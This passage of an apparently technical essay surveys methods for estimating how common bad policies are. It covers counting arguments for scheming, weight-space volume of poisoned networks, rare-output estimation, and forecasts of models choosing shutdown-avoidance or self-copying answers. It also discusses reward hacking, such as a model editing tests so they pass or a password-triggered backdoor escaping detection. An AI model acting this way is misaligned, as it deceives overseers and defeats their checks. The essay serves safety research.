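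A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that shows both possibilities. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and the agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. Counting every strategy that fits the training episodes would have predicted some bizarre strategy in both cases. The agent instead learned a simple but wrong rule when that rule fit the training data as well as the right one, and learned the right rule when the data ruled out the wrong one. When cheating scores as well as honesty, the situation resembles the version where the coin never moved.

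Defenders of counting also argue that the exact choice of probabilities hardly matters. In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one commenter maintains that friendly goals have a tiny share under almost any reasonable distribution, unless it is designed to favor them. The essay's author replies that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The commenter's own illustrative numbers largely support this reply. The commenter puts the odds that a superintelligent network with random weights is friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, but raises the chance to about 20% after pretraining and 50% after further training. On these numbers, the initial count is almost no help in predicting the final probability, which depends almost entirely on how training changes it.

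Carlsmith also uses the count in an argument that doesn't treat training as a random draw. If training moves a model to the nearest goal that earns the maximum reward, and scheming goals are very common, one of them is likely to be nearby. But early training has already pushed the model toward the rewarded goal, so a suitable honest goal is probably nearby too. Scheming goals may also all be far away, for example if they all require the model to start caring about the distant future. In that case, having more of them doesn't bring the nearest one closer.

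### Measuring a behavior's share of weight space

For the option of drawing weights at random, Scherlis and Belrose estimate how likely it is that a network with random initial weights would already behave like a particular trained network. Nora Belrose also co-wrote the critique of counting arguments.

They treat another setting of the weights as behaving the same as the trained network if its KL divergence from that network, averaged over a set of inputs, is below 0.01 nats. At this cutoff, it gives the trained network's outputs probabilities about 1% lower on average than the trained network does. They then pick a random direction in weight space and use binary search to find the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff.

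With n weights, volume grows with rⁿ, just as the area of a circle grows with r² and the volume of a ball with r³. The estimate therefore averages rⁿ over many directions. Scherlis and Belrose also account for how likely the initialization is to produce each point. Otherwise the volume could be infinite, because some weights have no effect on the outputs. The result covers only the region that straight lines from the trained network can reach without crossing the cutoff, so it leaves out equivalent networks elsewhere, such as copies with their neurons in a different order.

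Because the volume estimate raises the radius in each direction to the power n, the number of weights, rare wide directions dominate it. With 31 million weights, a direction with a 1% larger radius than another contributes about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much. A few hundred random directions will almost certainly miss the directions that contribute most. For example, suppose a region is shaped like a stretched ball, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. Nearly every random direction gives a radius of about 1.41, because the narrow axes limit it, but a round ball with the same volume would have a radius of 3.16. With a million weights, the typical estimate of the volume would be too small by about 350,000 orders of magnitude.

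Scherlis and Belrose correct for this by sampling the wide directions more often and then dividing by a factor that removes the resulting bias. They find these directions using records that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps of how strongly each weight affects the loss. The corrected figure is still effectively a lower limit, because the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10ᵐ. When two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is therefore almost certainly better. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close even the best estimates are to the true volume.

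For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000. The volume grew roughly with the cutoff to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters, so a cutoff ten times looser would raise the estimate by about 15 million orders of magnitude. Comparisons between estimates are therefore informative only if they use the same cutoff.

One such comparison helps explain why training misses bad networks that are close by. Scherlis and Belrose poisoned an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, using the same approach as Goldstein's group, and found that it had a smaller volume at the end of training than a normally trained one. They found this difference even when they measured volume on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. A poisoned network can therefore be close to a good one but have a much smaller volume, which makes training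 less likely to reach it. But the poisoned network had the larger volume until about step 30,000, so an early measurement would have given the opposite ranking.

Volume also shrank as Pythia learned more during training, so a small volume isn't in itself a sign of bad behavior. Memorizing wrong answers takes a lot of information, but cheating may not, because a model that always edits the tests to make them pass could follow a simpler rule than one that solves each problem.

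Scherlis and Belrose also give a formula that connects random weights to the results of training. For two sets of networks, A and B:

odds of A over B after training = (volume of A ÷ volume of B) × (average boost in A ÷ average boost in B)

The boost is how many times more likely training is to end at a given setting than initialization was to start there. If cheating networks have 1,000 times the volume of honest ones, but training boosts honest ones 10,000 times as much, the odds are ten to one in favor of honesty. If networks with equal scores always got equal boosts, the odds between honesty and undetected cheating would depend only on volume.

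There is some evidence that volume matters a lot. Chiang and colleagues, whose work Scherlis and Belrose discuss, guessed weights at random until a network fitted its training data, and found that these networks generalized about as well as trained ones on very simple tasks. But Scherlis and Belrose think that boosts are probably not equal in real networks. They hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but they haven't tested this. Calculating the share of bad policies would also require the total volume of all bad networks, and their method measures the volume around one network at a time.

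### Do safe policies have measure zero?

Yao (2025) makes the far stronger claim in *The Alignment Trap* that safe policies have measure zero in weight space, meaning that they take up no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. If Yao is right, the share of random weight settings that give bad policies is exactly 100% for every network, so measuring it could never tell us which network is more dangerous.

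Yao calls a policy perfectly safe if it causes no harm on any input. The main theorem applies to "robust" safety, which requires that, for every input, the policy avoid catastrophe on that input and on all others within a distance of ε. This tolerance concerns changes to the inputs, not the weights. It adds nothing, because the definition already covers every input. In the proof, Yao instead uses the smallest distance between any input and the boundary at which the network's decision changes, and counts a network as safe if this margin is at least ε.

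Yao's proof by contradiction has a gap. It supposes that the safe networks have some volume, which implies that the safe share of a ball around some safe network approaches 100% as the ball shrinks. Yao argues that every such ball contains an unsafe network, and takes this to be the contradiction. But the safe share can approach 100% even if every ball contains some unsafe networks. For example, every interval on the number line contains fractions, yet the numbers that aren't fractions make up its entire length.

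The claim that every ball contains an unsafe network also fails if any network has a margin above ε. Yao states that the margin changes continuously with the weights, so a small enough change to that network's weights leaves its margin above ε. The network therefore sits inside a ball of safe networks, which has nonzero volume, and one such network is enough to refute the theorem.

Yao's summary of the proof starts from the observation that the boundary between safe and unsafe networks is thin. That is usually true, but the safe region can still be large. Suppose a policy multiplies its input by a single weight w, and any output above 1 or below −1 is catastrophic. If the inputs range from −1 to 1, the policy is safe whenever w is between −1 and 1. The boundary is only two values, but if we draw w from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the policy is safe 68% of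 the time.

Perfect safety does have measure zero in some cases. If the same policy can receive inputs of any size, some input will cause a catastrophe unless w is exactly 0, and a random draw has zero probability of being exactly 0. The same is true if safety requires an output to equal one exact number. But allowing a small tolerance can change the result. If the inputs also follow a standard normal distribution and we accept a 1% chance of catastrophe, the 30% of random policies with w between about −0.39 and 0.39 qualify as safe.

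Yao drew 50,000 random linear policies and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01. If policies below that threshold had measure zero, the expected number would be 0. Perfectly safe policies could still have measure zero, as in the example with unlimited inputs. But Yao presents the experiment as support for the measure-zero results and claims that these extend to every positive tolerance.

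That extension reverses a set inclusion. Yao starts with a small tolerance for which the safe set supposedly has measure zero, then treats the safe set for a larger tolerance as a subset of that set. Raising the tolerance can only add policies, so the second set contains the first and may have positive measure.

Even blind guessing can find a policy below the threshold when 0.372% of policies are below it. By the formula for random draws, 804 guesses give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding a good policy by guessing the weights of a large network could be much harder, but the experiment provides no evidence about that.

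Yao also argues that training will almost never reach a safe policy, because a generic path through a high-dimensional space misses a thin enough set. Yao takes it as an axiom that the set of safe policies is that thin. Measure zero alone would not be enough, since a line on a sheet of paper has measure zero and a path across the sheet can easily cross it. The argument also assumes that training follows a generic path, although safety training deliberately steers toward safe behavior.

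Another of Yao's results is based on counting every policy equally, like the finding that 99.9% of the perfect scorers were bad. Four yes-or-no inputs have 16 possible combinations, so there are 65,536 ways to assign a yes or no to every combination. Yao assumes that only one of these assignments is safe. If just one combination were dangerous and the answers to the others didn't matter, half of the assignments would be safe.

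The 0.372% depends on how the policies were drawn. In the one-weight example with a 1% tolerance, drawing w from a distribution ten times as wide reduces the safe share from 30% to 3%, although the same policies are safe.

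## Estimating the share of bad policies by sampling

Once we have chosen the probability of drawing each policy, we can estimate the share of bad ones much as a pollster estimates a vote. We draw some policies at random, test each one and count the failures. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, gives the number of draws we need. If the true share is p and the share among n independent draws is p̂, then:

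P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, we set ε to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05. This gives n = ln 40/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 draws. The number of possible policies doesn't appear in the formula, so the same sample is enough for a thousand policies or a trillion. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. (Abel and colleagues use this inequality too, but the sample size they print grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². With the same constants, that would mean 184 draws for an error of 0.01, when 184 draws really give an error of about 0.1.)

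An error of 0.01 is small if the share is one half, but far too large if the share is one in a million. In the lava grid without slipping, 0.2% of policies reach the goal, so a sample of 500 policies, the size Abel and colleagues used, has a 38% chance of containing none of them. To estimate a rare share p to within 10% of its value, we need about 384/p draws, which is 384 million for a share of one in a million.

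If n sampled policies include no bad ones, we can be 95% confident that the true share of bad policies is below about 3/n. This is because a true share of p gives a (1 − p)ⁿ chance that all n draws are good, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 10,000 draws, the limit is about 0.03%.

The same rule applies to a single model's replies, but an upper bound of 0.03% may not be low enough there. If a developer checks 10,000 replies, finds no cheating, and then starts a reinforcement-learning run that samples 10 million, cheating at a rate of 0.03% would occur about 3,000 times in that run, and the reward could reinforce it each time.

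### Breaking a rare share into stages

For tasks with a finite number of states, Abel and colleagues propose replacing one tiny share with a chain of larger ratios. Suppose that good policies are rare and each state offers two actions. We put the states in some order and let Nᵢ be the number of policies that reach the threshold when they control only the first i states and the agent acts optimally in all the others. If the policy controls no states, every policy counts, provided that the optimal policy reaches the threshold. If it controls all S states, only the good policies count. Therefore:

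share of good policies = (N₁/N₀) × (N₂/N₁) × … × (N_S/N_(S−1))

In the three-state chain, with a threshold just above 1, N₀ is 8. When the policy controls state 1, only the four policies that go right there remain. Two remain when it also controls state 2, and one remains at the end. The share is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

With two actions, no ratio can be below 1/2. If a policy drops out when it takes control of one more state, it must have chosen the wrong action there, so the policy that differs from it only in that state stays in. Every policy that drops out has its own partner that stays, so at most half can drop out.

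Estimating several ratios near 1/2 takes far fewer draws than estimating one tiny number. In a 20-state chain where about one policy in a million is good, plain sampling would need about 400 million draws to estimate that share to within 10%. Estimating the 20 ratios separately would take about 7,700 draws each, or 154,000 in total. The method also works for rare bad policies, if the agent acts as badly as possible in the states that the policy doesn't control.

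To estimate the next ratio, we have to draw evenly from the policies that remain, but Abel and colleagues don't show how to do this in general. (Their proof mistakenly draws from the policies that survive the next stage, which would always give a ratio of 1.) We could draw from all policies and discard those already ruled out, but by the last stage of the 20-state chain we would keep only one in 524,288. Abel and colleagues suspect that a fast method exists, because mathematicians have solved similar problems, such as estimating the number of ways to pair up the points of a graph. Until someone finds one, the staged estimate is only a partial solution.

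### Guessing a network's weights

Many tasks have too many states to list, but we can still draw the weights of a neural network at random and test the resulting policy. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, used this to measure the difficulty of five standard control tasks. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a small network, with either no hidden layer or one or two hidden layers of four units.
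2. Draw every weight from a standard normal distribution.
3. Run the network for 20 episodes without any training, and record the average score and how much the scores vary.
4. Repeat this for 10,000 networks and sort them by average score.

The share of networks that score above a chosen threshold then estimates the share of good policies, with each policy weighted by how likely randomly drawn network weights are to produce it. In CartPole, where the policy must balance a pole on a moving cart, more than 3% of the simplest networks solved the task. At that rate, about 100 random networks give a 95% chance of finding a solution, and Oller and colleagues concluded that the task is too trivial for testing sophisticated algorithms.

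For harder tasks, the sample was too small to estimate a share. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A solution needs an average score of −110, but the best of the 10,000 simplest networks scored −120. By the 3/n rule, the share of solutions could be anything up to 0.03%.

For a fixed task and threshold, the share of good policies also depends on the network's design. In a version of MountainCar with continuous control, at least one of 10,000 sampled networks with two hidden layers reached the required score of 90, but none of the 10,000 without a hidden layer scored above 0. Adding bias terms, constants added to each unit's input, reduced the best two-layer score from 96 to 74. Oller and colleagues left open how well their analysis predicts the performance of different learning algorithms.

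### Two measures based on information

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues turned the same kind of random sample into a single number. In *Policy Information Capacity* (2021), they measured how much we learn about a policy's score by knowing its weights. Their policy information capacity (PIC) is:

PIC = H(R) − average over θ of H(R | θ)

Here R is the total score in an episode, θ is the network's weights, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability equal to −Σ p ln p over the possible outcomes. PIC is high when scores vary a lot between networks but each network scores consistently. For example, if half of the networks always score 1 and the other half always score 0, the overall entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, the entropy within each network is 0, and PIC is 0.69. If every network scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, both entropies are 0.69 and PIC is 0. A learner can't improve in that task,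 because changing the weights doesn't change the expected score.

PIC treats high and low scores alike. The second measure, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), replaces the score with a yes-or-no variable O, which stands for whether the episode was optimal:

P(O = yes) = exp((R − R_max)/η)

POIC = H(O) − average over θ of H(O | θ)

R_max is the best possible score, and the temperature η sets how quickly the probability drops as the score falls further below R_max. Furuta and colleagues choose the temperature that maximizes POIC.

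Neither measure gives the share of good policies. Both equal 0.056 whether 1% or 99% of networks always score 1 and the rest always score 0, although blind guessing solves the task almost immediately in the 99% case.

The original tests of POIC were encouraging. In a toy task, it fell from 0.087 to 0.062 to 0.049 as the number of correct steps required rose from one to two to three. Furuta and colleagues then ran 56,000 random networks for 1,000 episodes each on 12 benchmark tasks, including several simulated robots. They rated how easy each task was by averaging the results of many learning algorithms. POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with this rating, compared with 0.37 for the variance of the scores, and PIC did worse than POIC. Because there were only 12 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for POIC's correlation is wide, from about 0.43 to 0.94.

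Random networks' scores on a task had a correlation of only 0.14 with the learning algorithms' scores. If this holds more widely, random policies' scores predict the results of training poorly unless we process them in a cleverer way, as POIC is meant to do. Furuta and colleagues wrote that their method's biggest limitation is that it depends on how the weights are drawn. They also warned that measurements taken before training may not describe its later stages.

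### The robot-arm test

In the test by Nkhumise and colleagues, PIC rated a two-jointed robot arm easier than a one-jointed arm. The test covered both PIC and POIC on six tasks whose relative difficulty the researchers knew in advance. In each task, a simulated arm had to move its tip to a random target within 50 steps. One arm had a single 1-meter link, another had a single 1.65-meter link, and the third had two links of 0.95 and 0.70 meters, for the same total length as the second. Each arm was tested with a dense reward and a sparse reward, which made six tasks. The dense reward subtracted a penalty at every step for the squared distance to the target and for the effort used, so any progress improved the score. The sparse reward subtracted one point at every step unless the tip was within 5 centimeters of the target.

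Control theory implies that two joints are harder to control than one. A longer link should also be harder to control than a short one, because it magnifies any error in the joint's angle. Researchers also generally find sparse rewards harder to learn from than dense ones. Nkhumise and colleagues confirmed these expectations by training Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm, five times on each task. With dense rewards, the algorithm learned to control the short single link fastest, then the long one, then the two-link arm. With sparse rewards, it couldn't solve the two-link task until they added a technique that learns from failed attempts, and even then it took much longer than on the other arms.

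They then ran 10,000 random networks for 500 episodes each on every task. Higher values of PIC and POIC are supposed to mean easier tasks:

| Arm | PIC, dense | PIC, sparse | POIC × 1,000, dense | POIC × 1,000, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link, 1 m | 4.005 | 0.085 | 2.628 | 1.958 |
| One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 0.071 | 4.105 | 1.197 |
| Two links, 1.65 m in total | 4.200 | 0.046 | 0.725 | 0.946 |

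With sparse rewards, both measures rank the arms correctly by difficulty. With dense rewards, PIC reverses the order, rating the short single link hardest. POIC correctly rates the two-link arm hardest, but it rates the longer single link easier than the shorter one. POIC also rates the two-link task easier with sparse rewards (0.946) than with dense ones (0.725), although the learning algorithm needed extra help to solve the sparse version.

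POIC failed more badly in another test, in which Nkhumise and colleagues placed an obstacle in the two-link arm's way. Training took longer and ended with lower scores, but POIC rose from 0.725 to 21.31, by far the highest value of all. One possible reason is that a collision carried a 1,000-point penalty, so a network that merely avoided the obstacle may have looked close to optimal.

A larger sample wouldn't fix these rankings, because the estimates were already precise but didn't measure difficulty. Nkhumise and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times, and the differences were much larger than the sampling error. For instance, the PIC values of 4.153 and 4.200 have standard errors below 0.01.

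Nkhumise and colleagues offer a second explanation besides the scarcity of good policies among random networks. Training changes a network's weights and requires exploring the task, and sampling random networks with fixed weights doesn't measure how hard that exploration will be.

The way PIC is calculated may be another cause. The calculation sorted the scores into 100,000 bins, but each network had only 500 scores. These can fill at most 500 bins, so the estimated entropy within a network can't exceed ln 500, or 6.2, however unpredictable its scores are. The overall entropy can be as high as ln 100,000, or 11.5. So if the weights had no effect on the score, PIC should be 0, but the estimate could be as high as 5.3. The problem affects dense rewards, where scores vary continuously. Sparse scores are whole numbers from −50 to 0, for which 500 episodes are probably enough, and PIC ranked the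 arms correctly when rewards were sparse. But binning can't explain the errors of POIC, which doesn't use bins.

Simply plotting the random networks' scores was more reliable but less precise. The scores varied less for the two-link arm than for the single-link arms, and hardly at all for the two-link arm with sparse rewards, as we would expect if those tasks are harder. But the plots for the two single-link arms looked almost the same.

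Nkhumise and colleagues propose three repairs, each with a drawback:

- Build the policies from useful parts, such as ready-made arm movements, so that random settings cover more competent behavior. The result then depends on which parts we choose.
- Repeat the random sampling around the current weights at regular intervals during training, and average the results. The result then depends on the learning algorithm.
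- Measure how far random policies are from the optimal one. This requires knowing the optimal policy.

Developers also can't use repeated sampling during training to predict failures before the run begins. Measuring the distance to an optimal policy isn't practical for a language model, because nobody knows what the optimal policy is.

### Rare outputs of language models

With a language model, we usually have one policy and want to know how often it behaves badly, so we sample inputs and replies instead of weights. This estimates the starting rate of a behavior rather than the share of bad policies, but rare events pose the same problem for both estimates.

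*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simple version of the problem. Wu and Hilton fed random strings of tokens to small models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often each model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare one. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, which they found by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs. Never seeing the token in that many runs shows only that its probability is below about one in 22,000, which was already true of every token in the test.

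Importance sampling, one of their two approaches, draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change:

probability = average of p(x)/q(x) over the draws that produce the output, counting all other draws as 0

Here p(x) is the original probability of input x and q(x) is its altered probability. If an input normally comes up once in a million draws and we make it come up once in a hundred, each hit counts as 1/10,000 of a hit. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find tokens that made the target more likely. One version of their method adjusted each position in the input separately, and the other changed an existing input one token at a time.

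The paper's other approach, which doesn't need to find an input that produces the output, records the model's activations just before it chooses a token and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the output. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

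Both versions of importance sampling had lower errors than the recombination method, and all three did better than plain sampling. But importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behavior. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A model that misbehaves only when given a secret password could cause the same problem, because a search that never finds the password would give an estimate of zero.

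Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied the staged estimate to the same models and tokens. They fit a probability distribution to the model's activations and draw artificial activations from it. They score each one by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. They discard the activations below a threshold, copy the survivors, move each copy by small random steps that keep it above the threshold, then raise the threshold and repeat. Multiplying the fractions that survive each stage gives the probability, as in Abel and colleagues' chain of ratios. The random steps approximately solve the sampling problem that Abel and colleagues left open, but they produce activations rather than policies.

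The best method depends on how we penalize errors. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the staged method beat the recombination method for all three models. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Wu and Hilton used such a penalty, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and only 1.4 for one ten times too high. If a missed failure would be catastrophic, a developer may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

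Importance sampling looked worse here than in the original study because it often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which also removed the zeros. Parulekar and Liu point out that a developer who needs an estimate doesn't have the true probabilities.

The errors were still large, and varied from one token to another by between 0.6 and 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the method and setting. Some of this variation is noise in the values used as ground truth, since 4.3 billion runs produce only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion output. The staged method can also count activations that no real text would produce. Nobody has tested it on models with more than four layers, on realistic prompts or on behaviors longer than a single token. Parulekar and Liu mention work by Angell and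 colleagues (2026) that comes closer to real use. It applies importance sampling to whole replies, using a version of the model steered toward unsafe answers to estimate how often the original gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Another approach is to extrapolate from the riskiest cases in a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt can be risky even if the model's first reply to it is harmless. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. They then convert this to a score:

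ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Statistical theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest such scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. Suppose the line puts the highest elicitation probability, p, at 1 in 10,000 for 100 prompts and 1 in 1,000 for 1,000 prompts. The tenfold increase in prompts has then multiplied −ln p by 0.75, from 9.2 to 6.9. Each further tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.75 again, so the forecast for p is 0.6% for 10,000 prompts and 2% for 100,000.

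The main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fit a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

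Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

A second set of tests deals more directly with bad policies. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Each system prompt in effect creates a slightly different policy. They forecast what fraction of all the system prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned answer, using only samples in which none did. The forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the bell-curve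 method. This is a direct estimate of a small share of bad policies, although the policies all use the same weights and the questions were artificial.

Small risks also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%. When Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk from 1,000 prompts, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

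All these forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the sample and that the model stays the same. Users who adapt their prompts to get around a model's safeguards break the first assumption. Reinforcement learning breaks the second, because each update changes the model and therefore its elicitation probabilities, even if the prompts don't change.

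## Testing how small a reward error makes bad behavior optimal

Training moves toward policies with a high proxy reward, so it can select a bad policy even when bad policies are extremely rare. Suppose a robot has to set 20 switches, and all but one of the 1,048,576 combinations do the job and earn 1 point. The remaining combination leaves the job undone but corrupts the score counter, which then shows 1.01. Fewer than one policy in a million is bad, but a learner that finds the highest score will always choose the bad one.

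A more direct test is to ask how large an error in the reward has to be before a bad policy becomes optimal. In a small problem, this takes four steps:

1. Start with the true reward and add an error, such as a bonus for one action.
2. Find the policy that is optimal under the altered reward.
3. Calculate that policy's value under the true reward, and record how far it falls short of the best possible value.
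4. Increase the error until the policy counts as bad.

In the lava grid (1 for the goal, −1 for the lava) with no slipping and a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy enters the goal on its fifth move, which is worth 0.95⁴, or 0.81. The lava is one step closer, so entering it becomes optimal once the proxy reward for it exceeds 0.95, an error of more than 1.95. The proxy could instead add a small reward for every move that doesn't end the episode. At 0.05 per move, wandering forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, as much as entering the goal. Any larger reward makes it optimal never to finish, and the true value drops from 0.81 to 0.

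The second error is about 40 times smaller than the first, so the result depends heavily on which errors we try. We can't use the density of bad policies to choose between them, because that density depends only on the true reward.

The optimal policy's loss also jumps from nothing to everything just above 0.05 per move. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves more generally that where two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch a deterministic optimal policy from one to the other. Honesty and cheating tied in the ten-task example, so any bonus for cheating would have made constant cheating the only optimal policy.

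### Unhackable proxies

Some proxies might be safe to optimize without any such test. Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as unhackable if raising the proxy value can never lower the true value. Formally, two rewards are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that:

V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

A proxy reward is unhackable if it never reverses the owner's preference between two policies. It may still score two policies equally even when the owner prefers one.

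For the cleaning robot, the attic-only proxy is hackable, but one that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is not, if we consider only the eight deterministic policies. A small change in the rooms' true values can make an unhackable proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) more than cleaning the kitchen alone.

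Even these safe cases disappear when the robot can act randomly. Under the proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom, a robot that cleans the attic and kitchen has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 2. If it still cleans the attic but replaces the kitchen with a 10% chance of cleaning the bedroom, its proxy value rises to 1.1 and its true value falls to 1.1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens over the set of all stochastic policies, unless one of the rewards is constant (it gives every policy the same value) or the two rank all policies identically. The reason is that value is linear in how often a policy does each thing:

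V(π) = sum over all states s and actions a of R(s, a) × visits(s, a)

Here, visits(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. We can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A reward is then a direction in this space, and policies of equal value lie on flat slices at right angles to it. If two rewards point in different directions, their slices cross, and some small step raises the policy's value under one reward and lowers it under the other. Stochastic policies fill a solid region, so a small enough step from any policy inside the region reaches another policy.

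The argument needs only an open set of policies, however small, so it still applies if we consider only policies whose proxy value is close to the best, or only nearly deterministic ones.

A finite set of policies is different because there are gaps between the policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. We can find one by gradually rotating the true reward toward a reward that ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order. Just before the ranking reverses, the pair ties, and the reward at that point is unhackable. But there may be few such proxies. In a task with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, they found that reward functions could produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings,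 and in each of those only one pair of policies could tie without making all four equal.

Language models are stochastic, so in practice every proxy for them is hackable in this sense, and the definition is too strict to distinguish a dangerous proxy from a harmless one. It also counts reversals that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, yet a dishwashing reward is hackable partly because it ignores that possibility. They suggest counting the misranked policies instead, weighted by how likely training is to encounter them. This would measure how common bad steps are, but the weights are again difficult to choose.

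### A flat region of possible behavior

The size of the reward error needed to make bad behavior optimal depends on the shape of the region that policies can reach. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state task. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes it to an instrumental goal, which is a means to an end and has reward −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

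With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, the best possible policy repeats the full cycle, which takes 17 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 1.12 per step. The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal forever and earns −1 per step.

Suppose the proxy gives a reward of x at the instrumental goal instead of −1. Staying there averages x per step and the full cycle averages (20 + x)/17, so staying becomes optimal once x exceeds 1.25. An error of just over 2.25 in a single reward, on a scale where the largest reward is 20, makes the worst policy under the true reward optimal under the proxy. If the common state is harder to leave, with ε = 1/100, an error of 1.2 is enough.

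Marklund and colleagues explain this with a picture of a triangle. Each corner stands for spending all one's time in one of the three states, and every other division of time is a point inside. Policies can reach only a thin sliver along the bottom edge, because no policy can visit the terminal goal often. The policy that stays in the common state is at one end of the sliver, and the policy that stays at the instrumental goal is at the other. The best policy is at the sliver's third corner, slightly above the bottom edge.

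In this picture, a reward is an arrow, and the optimal policy is the corner farthest in the arrow's direction. The true reward points almost straight up, toward the terminal goal, so the best policy is optimal under it. But the sliver is so flat that tilting the arrow slightly to the side makes the instrumental corner, at the far end of the sliver, optimal instead.

Marklund and colleagues consider a reward error that comes from mixing the true reward with the value of each state, which is the reward the agent can expect from that state onward. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value. In the example with ε = 1/15, a proxy that is 13% value and 87% reward makes staying at the instrumental goal optimal. They prove that however small the share of value is, the worst policy becomes optimal under the proxy if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their theorem covers only this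 three-state task. They expect the same problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the states leading to them are unrewarding but easy to stay in.

### How optimization turns a corner

The same geometry explains why a proxy can help at first and do harm later. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) plots policies by their visit counts, as Skalse and colleagues did. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces and deterministic policies at its corners. The paper measures the difference between two rewards as the angle between their directions.

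In a simplified example, a robot spends a fraction a of its time cleaning the attic and a fraction k cleaning the kitchen, and is idle the rest of the time. The true value is 2a + 3k and the proxy is 3a + 2k, so the two rewards are 22.6 degrees apart. The robot starts with 20% of its time in each room. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to clean both rooms more, until the robot is never idle and spends 56% of its time in the attic and 44% in the kitchen. At that point the true value has risen from 1.00 to 2.44. The only way to raise the proxy further is to move time from the kitchen to the attic. If training continues, the robot ends up spending all its time in the attic, and the true value falls to 2.

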